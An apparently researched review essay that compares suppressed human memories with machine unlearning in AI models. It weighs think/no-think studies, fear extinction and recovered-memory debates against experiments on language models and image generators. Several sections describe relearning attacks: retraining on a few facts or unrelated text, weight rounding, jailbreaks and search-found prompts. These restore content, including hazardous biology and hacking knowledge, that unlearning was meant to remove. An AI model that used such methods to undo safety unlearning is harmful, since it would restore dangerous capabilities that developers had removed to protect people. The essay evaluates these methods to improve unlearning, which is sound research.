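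To find out whether stored information affects behaviour, researchers have to change something and observe the result. In mice, they can switch on labelled cells, and in a network, they can add noise to a concept vector. A probe on its own changes nothing, so if it succeeds, the network could still have usable knowledge or only a remnant that it can no longer turn into an answer.

Attacks on unlearned models provide some evidence that the information left after unlearning matters. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared models' activations before and after unlearning and measured how much information about the forgotten data appeared in both. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known methods of reconstructing the data. This is only a correlation, but the remaining information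 is probably useful in at least some cases.

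## Whether suppressed human memories come back

If people can't recall a word just after suppressing it but can recall it the next day without being told it in the meantime, the memory must have survived, because waiting cannot restore a memory that no longer exists. Most of the human experiments described so far tested memory only in the same session as the suppression, so they could not show this.

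### Direct suppression after hours, weeks and months

In *Suppression-induced forgetting diminishes following a delay of either sleep or wake* (Davidson, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2019), 50 people learned 48 pairs of a word and a picture, half of them with unpleasant pictures. They then used direct suppression on 16 of the pictures, ten times each, for four seconds at a time. Seventeen people took the memory test after a five-minute break. The other 33 took it after three and a half hours, during which about half of them napped and the rest sat quietly in a chair.

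People tested after five minutes recalled 85% of the suppressed pictures and 96% of the baseline ones. People tested after three and a half hours recalled 93% of both, and their results were about five times as likely if suppression caused no forgetting as if it caused some. Napping made no detectable difference.

A gap like this can close because the suppressed memories come back or because the baseline memories fade to the same level. Only a rise in recall of the suppressed memories suggests that they were blocked. In this experiment, recall was about seven points higher in the later test for the suppressed pictures and three points lower for the baseline pictures, so the gap seems to have closed mostly because the suppressed memories came back. But different people took the two tests, and the seven-point difference would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

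In Schechtman, Lampe and colleagues (2021), *Sleep reactivation did not boost suppression-induced forgetting*, 31 people still recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words nearly two hours after they had stopped suppressing. They had suppressed each of those words 12 times, also without substitutes, and then had a 90-minute nap. During the nap, the researchers tried to deepen the forgetting by quietly playing some of the reminder words, each after a sound that had earlier meant "don't think of it". This didn't work, and among pairs that people had learned poorly, the recordings improved memory for the suppressed words. The recordings contained only the reminders, so any improvement had to come from something the sleeper's brain still stored. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is only a hint.

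The forgetting caused by suppression seems to disappear within a week. Nørby, Lange and Larsen (2010), in *Forgetting to forget*, found that people recalled fewer neutral nouns right after suppressing them, but not a week later. The same amount of suppression practice did not reduce recall of emotional nouns, even immediately. Nørby and colleagues conclude that suppression interferes with immediate retrieval but does not cause long-term forgetting. Anderson and Hanslmayr, who favour the inhibition account, also accept that the forgetting may be gone after a week.

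Personal memories follow a similar course. In *To think or not to think, that is the question* (Noreen and MacLeod, 2014), 24 people who had never been depressed each provided 12 positive and 12 negative memories from their own lives. They practised recalling some of these and keeping others out of mind. An immediate test showed forgetting of both the positive and the negative memories they had suppressed, but a test 12 to 13 months later did not. A second study with 27 people gave the same result after three to four months.

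People who had been less successful at forgetting in the immediate test were more likely to show a rebound later, recalling the suppressed memories better than the baseline ones. There is a simpler explanation for this than the return of the white bear. Each person suppressed only a few memories, and for some people these may have been more memorable than the baseline ones from the start. Those people would then have recalled the suppressed memories better in both tests. Davidson and colleagues cite two other studies that found a rebound, one after a week and one after three hours of sleep late in the night, but they found none themselves.

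One laboratory session may be too little to cause lasting forgetting. People with a distressing memory might suppress it for months and try much harder. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, partly tested this with 120 adults in 16 countries. Participants listed future events, including some they feared, and gave each one a reminder word and a key detail. Over three days, 61 of them suppressed fears and 59 suppressed neutral events, each event 36 times. Right after the training, they recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of the baseline events, but this difference was gone three months later.

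The suppressed events had not come back, though. People still recalled far fewer details of these events than before the training, and by then they remembered the baseline events no better than the suppressed ones. There was no sign of a rebound either. Of the people who had suppressed fears, 14 now found those fears more vivid than before the training, compared with 21 for the baseline fears. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* also reports that over 80% of participants said they used direct suppression in their own lives in the long term. Some of them may have suppressed the baseline fears too, which would also have closed the gap.

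### A day after thinking of something else

Thought substitution has produced the longest-lasting forgetting in these experiments. In *Self-initiated use of thought substitution can lead to long term forgetting*, Hotta and Kawaguchi (2009) had people learn pairs of unrelated words and then avoid thinking of some of the partners four or 12 times. Words avoided 12 times were harder to recall than baseline words, immediately and 24 hours later. People who had thought of something else during the task recalled fewer of these words than people who had not. According to Davidson and colleagues, only people who used substitutes still showed forgetting after 24 hours.

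People chose whether to use substitutes, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried. The same people also took both tests, and recalling a word makes it easier to recall later. Because people recalled more of the baseline words than the avoided words on the first test, that test may have strengthened the baseline words more. This could have made the gap in recall last until the next day.

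| Study | How people kept the memory out of mind | Delay | Recall compared with baseline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schechtman and colleagues | Direct suppression | Nearly 2 hours | Lower |
| Davidson and colleagues | Direct suppression | 3.5 hours | No detectable difference |
| Hotta and Kawaguchi | Thought of something else | 24 hours | Lower |
| Hotta and Kawaguchi | Did not use a substitute | 24 hours | No detectable difference |
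| Nørby and colleagues | Told to suppress neutral words | 1 week | No detectable difference |
| Noreen and MacLeod | Told not to think of personal memories | 3–4 months and 12–13 months | No detectable difference |
| Mamat and Anderson | Direct suppression over three days | 3 months | No detectable difference |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the substitute was still interfering with the old word after a day. If so, the forgetting depends more on how long the substitute lasts than on damage to the old memory. Hotta and Kawaguchi's participants also made up their own substitutes, and substitutes learned beforehand might last longer.

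Noreen, O'Connor and MacLeod (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Direct and Indirect Suppression of Autobiographical Memories*, used stronger substitutes. They had 22 people block one personal memory by thinking of another they had learned to associate with the same cue. People forgot some of the original memory, as they also did after direct suppression. But the test was on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show how long the forgetting lasted.

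### Why old associations recover

When people learn to pair "moss" with "north" and later with "damp", they recall "damp" more easily at first. Over time, "north" becomes easier to recall relative to "damp", even without practice. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery.

The old association doesn't have to grow stronger for this to happen. Suppose that the chance of giving the old answer depends on the strengths of both:

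$$P(\text{old}) = \frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{old}} + S_{\text{new}}}$$

In a made-up example, if "north" has a strength of 4 and "damp" a strength of 8, people say "north" a third of the time. If "north" fades to 3 and "damp" to 2 over the next week, people say "north" 60% of the time, even though both are weaker. The assumption behind these numbers goes back to the psychologist Adolf Jost, who proposed in 1897 that if two associations are equally strong, the older one fades more slowly from then on.

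Extinguished fears return in a similar way. A rat that gets a shock whenever it hears a tone learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. The fear often comes back after a few weeks, even with no further shocks. It can also come back at once if the rat hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened. So extinction can't have erased the original learning. The rat seems to have also learned that the tone is safe, and this newer knowledge depends more on the time and place.

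The time of the test can change the conclusion. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, people learned to fear two signals, and researchers reminded them of one before extinguishing the fear of both. Half an hour later, fear of both signals was still low, as measured by changes in skin conductance. By the next day, fear had returned only for the signal they had not been reminded of.

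Spontaneous recovery is easiest to explain when there is a substitute that can fade. Direct suppression provides no substitute word, but in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, people learn to respond to the old memory by sitting quietly, and this response could fade in the same way. Inhibition could also explain recovery if it lasts only a few hours. The delayed tests don't distinguish between interference and inhibition, but they count against the idea that a session of suppression permanently damages a memory.

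It is much harder to draw conclusions when a memory does not return. The person may still be practising the substitute, or the old cue may have permanently lost its link to an intact memory. The memory may also have faded through ordinary forgetting, as Mamat and Anderson's baseline events did. Even the fear that had not returned after a day might return after a month or in another room.

### Memories that have had a week to settle

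Most of these experiments used words or pictures that people had just learned, but in real life a substitute usually competes with a much older memory. New memories are fragile and become more stable over time, a process called consolidation. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Retrieval suppression induced forgetting on 1-week-old consolidated episodic memories*, tested whether suppression and interference still work after a week.

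The design was like that of the earlier experiment with "wisdom" and "gardener", except that people learned the 30 words a week before the training. In the training, they studied new partners for ten of the words and used direct suppression on another ten, 12 times each, with only one of the two cues. Five minutes later, they tried to recall all the old words from both cues.

In the first two experiments, people briefly saw the old pairs again before training, but in the third they did not. Some researchers think that such a reminder makes a settled memory changeable for a while. The table shows the size of the forgetting effect in each experiment.

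| Experiment | New partner, trained cue | New partner, other cue | Suppression, trained cue | Suppression, other cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, 34 people | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Reminder, 31 people | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| No reminder, 32 people | 0.14 | 0.22 | About 0 | 0.79 |

Without the reminder, studying a new partner caused no reliable forgetting with either cue. Suppression still made words harder to recall from the other cue. This suggests that learning a substitute weakens a settled memory less than direct suppression does.

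The evidence that the reminder made the difference is weaker. When Wang and Zhu compared the first and third experiments, the change in the pattern barely reached statistical significance, and it disappeared once they accounted for how often the old words had come to mind during training. The reminder also showed people the old words again, so the training may have disrupted a fresh memory of the reminder rather than the week-old memory.

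Strangely, people in the third experiment could recall suppressed words normally from the cue they had used for suppression. Wang and Zhu think seeing this cue 12 times strengthened its link to the word and hid the damage. Even if they are right, the words were still in memory and the usual cue still led to them. In a 2016 experiment that Wang and Zhu discuss, suppression caused no forgetting of memories that were only a day old, but the researchers used only the original cues.

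The new partners may also have been weak substitutes. People only had to study them, and Wang and Zhu did not test how well people had learned them. Earlier experiments suggest that recalling a substitute affects the old memory more than reading the substitute does. Still, the result fits the finding in mice that new experiences disrupt a fresh memory more easily than a settled one, so an old, well-learned memory is probably harder to displace than most word-pair experiments suggest.

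### Recovered memories of trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s, a number of adults reported remembering abuse from their childhood after years without any memory of it. Many were in therapy at the time. Some therapists believed that the mind represses traumatic memories, keeping them intact but out of reach. Many memory researchers doubted this and warned that therapy could create memories of things that never happened.

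Anderson and Green's experiment, which they offered as a model for repression, supports only a modest version of the idea. People can make a memory harder to recall by deliberately keeping it out of mind, and it may become easier to recall again later. Someone who has long avoided thinking about an event might therefore be surprised by how much they remember when they encounter a new reminder. But the forgetting in these experiments is small and mostly short-lived. People who suppressed personal memories forgot details, but Noreen and colleagues note that they still remembered that the events had happened to them. That is much less forgetting than losing all memory of repeated abuse for 20 years. Participants also suppress memories on purpose, whereas repression is supposed to happen unconsciously.

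The finding by Nørby and colleagues that people could not suppress emotional words at all is weaker evidence against repression than The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggested. Davidson's participants forgot unpleasant pictures at least as readily as neutral ones, and neither nouns nor pictures are much like abuse. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder provide better evidence because, as Niczyporuk points out, their memories keep intruding even though they try to avoid them. Trauma therefore often leaves people with memories that come to mind too easily, although this doesn't rule out that others forget.

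A memory that seems to come back may also be false. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists led some volunteers to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, although their families said it had never happened. Repeatedly questioning people about an event and encouraging them to imagine it can create a false memory, which may feel as real as a true one. Researchers running a think/no-think experiment can check every answer against the list that people learned, but a therapist has no such list. Some people have recovered memories of abuse that other evidence later supported, and some may have remembered the abuse from time to time and forgotten that they had. Only outside evidence, such as medical records or another witness, can settle whether a recovered memory is true, however vivid it is or however sure the person feels.

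## What redirected networks regain from a little training

A finished network's weights do not change with time, so nobody can wait for its old content to return. Researchers can instead train the network a little more and measure how fast the content comes back. The idea goes back to the 19th-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings:

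$$\text{savings} = \frac{t_{\text{first}} - t_{\text{again}}}{t_{\text{first}}}$$

In a made-up example, someone needs 20 minutes to learn a list and 12 minutes to relearn it a month later. The savings are 8/20, or 40%, even if the person couldn't recall any items before relearning.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes adults who left Korea as young children and grew up with adoptive families in Sweden or the Netherlands. They usually remember no Korean, yet they relearn its sound contrasts unusually fast. However, they did worse at judging Korean grammar than Swedish speakers who had not been adopted. Fast relearning can therefore come from one part of what a person once knew while the rest is gone.

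### Telling recovery from fresh learning

A network that answers correctly after retraining may have recovered the answer or learned it from scratch, so Lynch and colleagues' retraining of the Harry Potter model was inconclusive. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that without a baseline, the number of training steps does little to settle which happened.

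To check whether the knowledge remains, researchers divide the forgotten facts into two sets, retrain the network on one, and test it only on the other. The facts have to be independent. For instance, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If training on the first date brings back the second, the network still had the second. This can happen if unlearning gave the network a general tendency to get dates wrong, which training on some dates would then undo for all of them.

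The test also needs a network that never learned the facts, since retraining could improve guessing or teach the question format. The figures below are invented. Each network trains on 80 facts and then answers four-choice questions about 20 others, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 25% | 30% |
| Redirected, facts removed | 25% | 30% |
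| Redirected, facts still stored | 30% | 85% |

Only the rise above 30% counts as recovery. If the network that never learned the facts had also reached 80%, the 85% would be almost no evidence of recovery, because that would mean a network could work out the test answers from the training facts.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a network that had truly lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

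$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the original weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $I$ measures how much the new weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the untrained facts as a practical substitute.

They tested three methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. One combines reversed training with ordinary training on material to keep. Another is RMU, which pushes activations towards noise. In the third, the network trains on wrong answers to the questions. This resembles redirection most, although each question gets several substitutes instead of one. Deeb and Roger retrained each network on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They measured recovery as

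$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned network after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original network after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, such as the dates of 20th-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. These figures come from networks that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back many of the dates.

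The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the network regained, because correct guesses count in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if the original network scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained network scored 61.6%. If we subtract 25 points for guessing from both scores, the network would still have recovered about 81% of its knowledge.

The results were different for the birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the network by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% after reversed training and after training on wrong answers. A network that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. So if the original network knew nearly all of them, networks treated with the latter two methods did little better after retraining than one that had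 never learned them.

This is the best evidence so far that training on substitutes can remove something, but it may not apply to older knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. The facts that Shao and colleagues taught by fine-tuning were also easy to suppress across many languages.

Retraining might have failed to recover birthdays that were still in the network, but Deeb and Roger have some evidence against this. They taught birthdays to the first half of a network's layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half, so they knew the suppressed birthdays were still there. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays up to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden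 birthdays in at least one case, although it might miss facts hidden in many separate places.

The birthday result also shows how easily a flawed test can mislead. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the lost information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery largely disappeared.

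### Training on something else

If a network recovers forgotten facts after training on something unrelated, it probably didn't relearn them from that training. Dang and colleagues made networks forget material about dangerous biology and hacking, then retrained them on one of the two subjects. The networks regained the ability to answer questions about the other subject too. This happened whether the researchers had pushed the activations towards noise or towards a meaningful direction such as truthfulness.

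The form of the retraining text seems to matter more than its topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentences similar in structure to the forgotten ones restored more content than sentences on the same topic. If networks were mainly relearning the facts, the topic should have mattered more. The result fits Ren and colleagues' description of damage to harmless shared words, since training on similarly structured sentences would repair that damage.

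In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used reversed training to make Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds. Its accuracy on these texts fell from 78.9% to zero. They then compared several kinds of retraining text. The table gives the model's accuracy after retraining and the amount of retraining text as a share of the forgotten material.

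| Amount of text | Forgotten texts | Texts it was meant to keep | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Much of the 65.7% in the last column may reflect a renewed ability to write English and code rather than surviving knowledge of the forgotten texts. Accuracy on abstracts and code presumably means how often the network predicts the next token correctly, and any competent language model can do that for many tokens in a text it has never seen. Reversed training had also wrecked the network's general abilities, and training on unrelated text could restore those even though it can't teach the wording of a particular abstract. A comparison with a network that had never seen the forgotten texts would have shown how much of the accuracy came from general ability.

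Retraining on the forgotten texts has the opposite weakness, because it can teach them again. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, accuracy after retraining reached 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. A network can't recover more than it originally had, so some of the gain must be newly learned. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and relearning may have strengthened useful features.

With that caution, methods that supply an alternative answer resisted retraining about as poorly as the others. AltPO, which trains a network to prefer an alternative answer to the old one, lowered accuracy to 19.8%, and retraining raised it to 75.9%. For RMU, accuracy fell to 22.1% and rose to 78.5%. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about invented authors. Networks trained to answer "I don't know" quickly regained the old answers, as did networks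 put through reversed training. A newer method slowed the recovery, but less than training from scratch without the facts did.

### Storing the weights less precisely

Engineers often round a network's weights so that it takes up less memory. Two papers, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Yoon and colleagues, cite an experiment in which rounding brought back content that a network had supposedly forgotten. Rounding teaches the network nothing, so the content must have survived. This avoids the main problem with retraining, which is that it might teach the network the content again.

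Small changes to the weights would explain the result. Suppose a weight was 0.31 before unlearning and 0.33 afterwards. If engineers then round the weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.3, and the effect of unlearning on that weight disappears. The same thing could happen to billions of weights at once.

Larger changes should survive rounding, and Xu and colleagues describe a case consistent with this. After 100 rounds of unlearning, storing each weight in four bits left accuracy on the forgotten texts at zero. Rephrased prompts, a jailbreak and five examples of the forgotten material raised it to at most 0.03%. Retraining on those texts brought it back to 78.2%. Someone who had tried only prompts and rounding might have concluded that the network could not easily be restored.

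### Bringing back a concept from a few pictures

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, did a similar experiment with image generators. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers had erased a concept, and trained a small set of extra weights on a few pictures of that concept and variations of them. An automatic classifier then checked how often each network drew the concept. Their recovery score is

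$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{erased}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{erased}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of pictures in which the classifier finds the concept. A score of 100% means that the retrained network draws it as often as the original did. The table gives the score for three harmless objects.

| Method | How it erases | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
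| FMN | Retrains attention layers | 92% | 75% | 48% |
| SalUn | Changes the weights most relevant to the concept | 85% | 62% | 51% |
| ESD | Steers pictures away from the concept | 81% | 72% | 49% |
| SPM | Adds small modules that block the concept | 65% | 75% | 21% |
| AdvUnlearn | Trains the text encoder against evasive prompts | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| SH | Changes the weights most sensitive to the concept | 0% | 2% | 0% |

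Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, in which the network keeps the concept but no longer links it to its name, from long-term forgetting, in which training has replaced the concept. They take fast recovery as a sign of short-term forgetting and slow recovery as a sign of long-term forgetting.

But slow recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was replaced. AdvUnlearn, like the method of Farashah and colleagues, trains the text encoder, so the layers that draw the picture may still store the parachute even though training on a few pictures did not restore normal access to it. SH may have failed to recover because the network was damaged more generally. After SH was used to erase nudity, the network's pictures scored 129 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, compared with 17 for the original network.

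UCE, the redirection method that calculates its edit in one step, is an even clearer counterexample. Polowczyk and colleagues tested it only on nudity, where its recovery score was 19%. Yet prompts found by search could make the edited network produce nudity in 80% of cases before any retraining. Lu and colleagues also found that a better input could still elicit most objects and styles after a UCE edit. A network can therefore still contain the old content even when one kind of training does little to restore it.

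High scores are also ambiguous because people commonly use small sets of extra weights to teach image generators new concepts, so some of the parachutes may reflect new learning rather than recall. Polowczyk and colleagues partly checked for this in the nudity experiment by retraining on pictures of one sex only. The networks then drew the other sex much as the original network had. This suggests that they had kept the concept, but a network that had never had it might also have generalised from one sex to the other.

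### Networks that resist relearning

Some recent methods resist relearning much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's design, including their questions about historical dates, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They started from RMU and from MLP Breaking, which trains part of each layer to give outputs unrelated to its original ones, and altered both to avoid the directions in which activations vary most.

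| Network | General knowledge | Dates before retraining | Dates after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 68.4% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU, altered | 57.2% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 60.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking, altered | 63.8% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by what facts share. A few directions account for most of the variation in a network's activations, and many facts depend on them. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and practice with a few facts can reverse that change for all of them. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is

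$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary in that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps, and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the exponent is 0.03, and the same retraining reverses only 3%.

The altered version of MLP Breaking is the more impressive, since it hardly harmed general knowledge and kept accuracy on the dates to only about six points above guessing after retraining. But the formula describes how hard the change is to undo, not whether the dates are gone, so longer or different retraining might still recover them. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test whether redirection to a substitute would become as resistant to retraining if altered in the same way.

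Xu and colleagues found weaker resistance to retraining when they changed only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified, because in their main experiments retraining on a tenth of the forgotten texts restored performance. The network had also lost 14 points on the texts it was meant to keep.

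General damage can make a network look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured target knowledge and wider changes in 11 networks. After RMU, which had mostly affected the target, retraining restored 27 points of accuracy. Networks with large general changes recovered little because their overall behaviour had collapsed. A relearning test should therefore also include material the network was meant to keep.

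Results also depend on the retraining text. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood fine-tuning in general. Its own method held up best against training on Wikipedia but not against training on documents related to the forgotten subject.

Slow relearning can even mean that earlier training is getting in the way. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned text generated by rules at several levels, then trained on text that lacked some of those rules. At most levels, it later relearned the missing rules faster than an untrained network learned them. This advantage shrank as the network spent longer training without the rules, so access may fail quickly while the underlying knowledge fades more slowly. At the lowest level, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because the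 network first had to undo its suppression of the rules.

### General skill or a surviving trace

A network may relearn something quickly because it is good at learning that kind of thing. Someone who speaks Spanish will probably learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only Korean, even if neither has studied Italian before. An untrained network is therefore an unfair comparison for one that has already learned most of the rules or the language.

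Plantinga and colleagues tried to separate general skill from a surviving trace of a lost language. They trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then abruptly switched them to another, such as from German to French. About 4,000 training updates after the switch, a network switched from German predicted German text from the sound with 25.9% accuracy, hardly better than its 25.4% with scrambled sound. Yet networks later relearned their lost language 14% faster than networks without early exposure learned it.

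Another comparison used networks that had started with a related language, such as English instead of German. Part of the benefit came from general experience with similar sounds, but networks that had once learned the language itself still relearned it faster, so something specific to that language had survived.

The networks kept only traces of their first language, mainly in the earliest layers, which process features of sound more basic than individual speech sounds. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced those layers with layers from a network that had no early exposure to the language, much or all of the advantage disappeared. These networks had switched languages without being trained to suppress the first one, so redirection may leave different traces. But the experiment shows that a network can relearn quickly from a small remnant of what it once knew. Such a remnant could help a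 network relearn the date of Pac-Man but could not supply the date itself, so the facts Deeb and Roger recovered are better evidence of surviving content than relearning speed alone.

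## Comparison with a network that never had the knowledge

A low score after redirection means little without a comparison. A careful relearning test therefore includes a network that never had the knowledge. Many researchers also define forgetting by this comparison, requiring the network to be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data. The meaning of "removed" then depends on the choice of reference network.

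### What counts as a match

Yoon and colleagues, who want to keep the word "unlearning" for this, distinguish an exact form from an approximate one. Suppose that engineers want a network to forget a set $F$ of its training data. They could throw the network away and train a new one on everything except $F$. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so repeating it many times would give many slightly different networks. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same networks with the same probabilities as retraining does, and approximate if the probabilities are close. In one common version, the following must hold for every set $S$ of possible networks:

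$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

The same must hold with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is zero, and half of all retrained networks would get a certain question right, then between 45% and 55% of unlearned networks must get it right.

A score of zero can therefore be a failure. If a network retrained without the knowledge would get some of the questions partly right, a network that refuses them all resembles it less than one that sometimes answers. The standard test with invented authors originally included a retrained network for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers left it out and judged forgetting only by whether the network had lost the answers.

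A network that has lost the answers can also keep other benefits from the data, and these are easy to miss. In one example, a company trains a network on maths solutions it had no right to use. The network later stops reproducing those solutions but is still better at maths because of them. Under the retraining definition, it has to lose this improvement as well, unless a network trained without the solutions would be equally good at maths.

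Redirecting a concept to a chosen substitute fails the definition almost by design. A network that had never read about Stephen King might produce a made-up title for his first novel, but nothing in its training would lead it to name *The Art of the Deal*. This supports Yoon and colleagues' description of replacement training as editing, whether or not the old content survives.

The Harry Potter method is harder to classify because it imitates a network that was never trained on the novels. Yoon and colleagues count it as editing too, but *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among attempts to remove the influence of particular texts.

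### Which data to leave out

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. One, which they call "untraining", is removing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, and the reference for comparison is a network trained without those examples. They keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent, and the reference is a network trained without any example of that concept.

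In one illustration, a network has learned to classify shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. Many other circles remain in the training data, but few other stars. A network retrained without the forget set still recognises the two circles, because it learned what a circle looks like from the others, but it gets the star wrong. A network retrained without any circles or stars gets all three wrong.

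To measure how much a network depends on one training example, Triantafillou and colleagues use a score from earlier research:

$$\text{memorisation} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with it}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

The same idea applies to a whole book. Suppose a network names Harry Potter's best friends correctly 95% of the time if it trained on the novels, and 90% if it only saw film reviews and fan discussions. The novels add only five percentage points, so removing their influence should hardly change the network's accuracy.

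The redirected Llama 2 still produced "Mudblood", but a network trained on everything except the novels might well do so too. In that case, the answer would not show that redirection had failed to remove the novels' influence, though it would still be a clear failure if the goal was to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter.

A network carefully retrained without some content can still produce it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a phone number. A network retrained without the number still learns the format of phone numbers and could generate that one. Similarly, an image generator retrained without copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something very like him, perhaps because its training data includes people in Halloween costumes. Engineers could also leave out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but the network would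 then lose far more than they intended.

Yoon and colleagues reply that a correctly unlearned network should still give an answer that the remaining data supports, and that a company that wants the network to withhold that answer is asking for something other than unlearning. This position is consistent, but it won't reassure a company worried that its model could work out a weapon recipe from ordinary chemistry. The reference network is still useful here, because it shows how much of the answer a model can infer from the remaining data alone.

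### Why an edit may be unable to match retraining

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different training data can lead to practically the same weights. Each training update averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples, and a different batch can give almost the same average. Without changing the network, a company could therefore construct a training history that omits the disputed data and claim that the network has forgotten that data.

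Thudi and colleagues compare training data to Lego bricks borrowed from friends to build a castle. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical brick that is still unused, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. They conclude that only an audit of the procedure can prove unlearning. This matters for someone with a legal right to have their data deleted, but less for whether old content survives, because two networks with identical weights hold the same knowledge, whatever data it came from.

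The result of retraining can also depend on information that the finished network no longer has. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns where "large" numbers begin and stores only the smallest number labelled large. It stores 3 whether the numbers labelled large are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored 3 isn't enough to determine which is right.

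Radić and colleagues prove that for this program, and for several standard learning methods, no edit based only on the finished model and the data to forget can always come close to the result of retraining. The program could avoid this limit by memorising more of its data, but the amount it needs to memorise grows at least in proportion to the number of examples it may later have to forget. Engineers who still have the rest of the training data don't face this limit.

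The order of training causes a further problem. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages. Three stages taught them to follow instructions, answer questions about invented authors and solve maths problems, always in that order. The other stage taught them to refuse unsafe requests and came first, second, third or last. Yu and colleagues then made every model unlearn the refusals.

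The four versions of each model, which differed only in when they were taught the refusals, diverged within a few updates of unlearning. They should have ended up alike, because retraining without the refusals would involve the same three stages in the same order for every version. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the refusals had been taught last. After reversed training on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average log-probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9 if the refusals had been taught first, but by only 2.9 if they had been taught last. In the largest models, the effect on maths accuracy differed by as much as 20% between orders.

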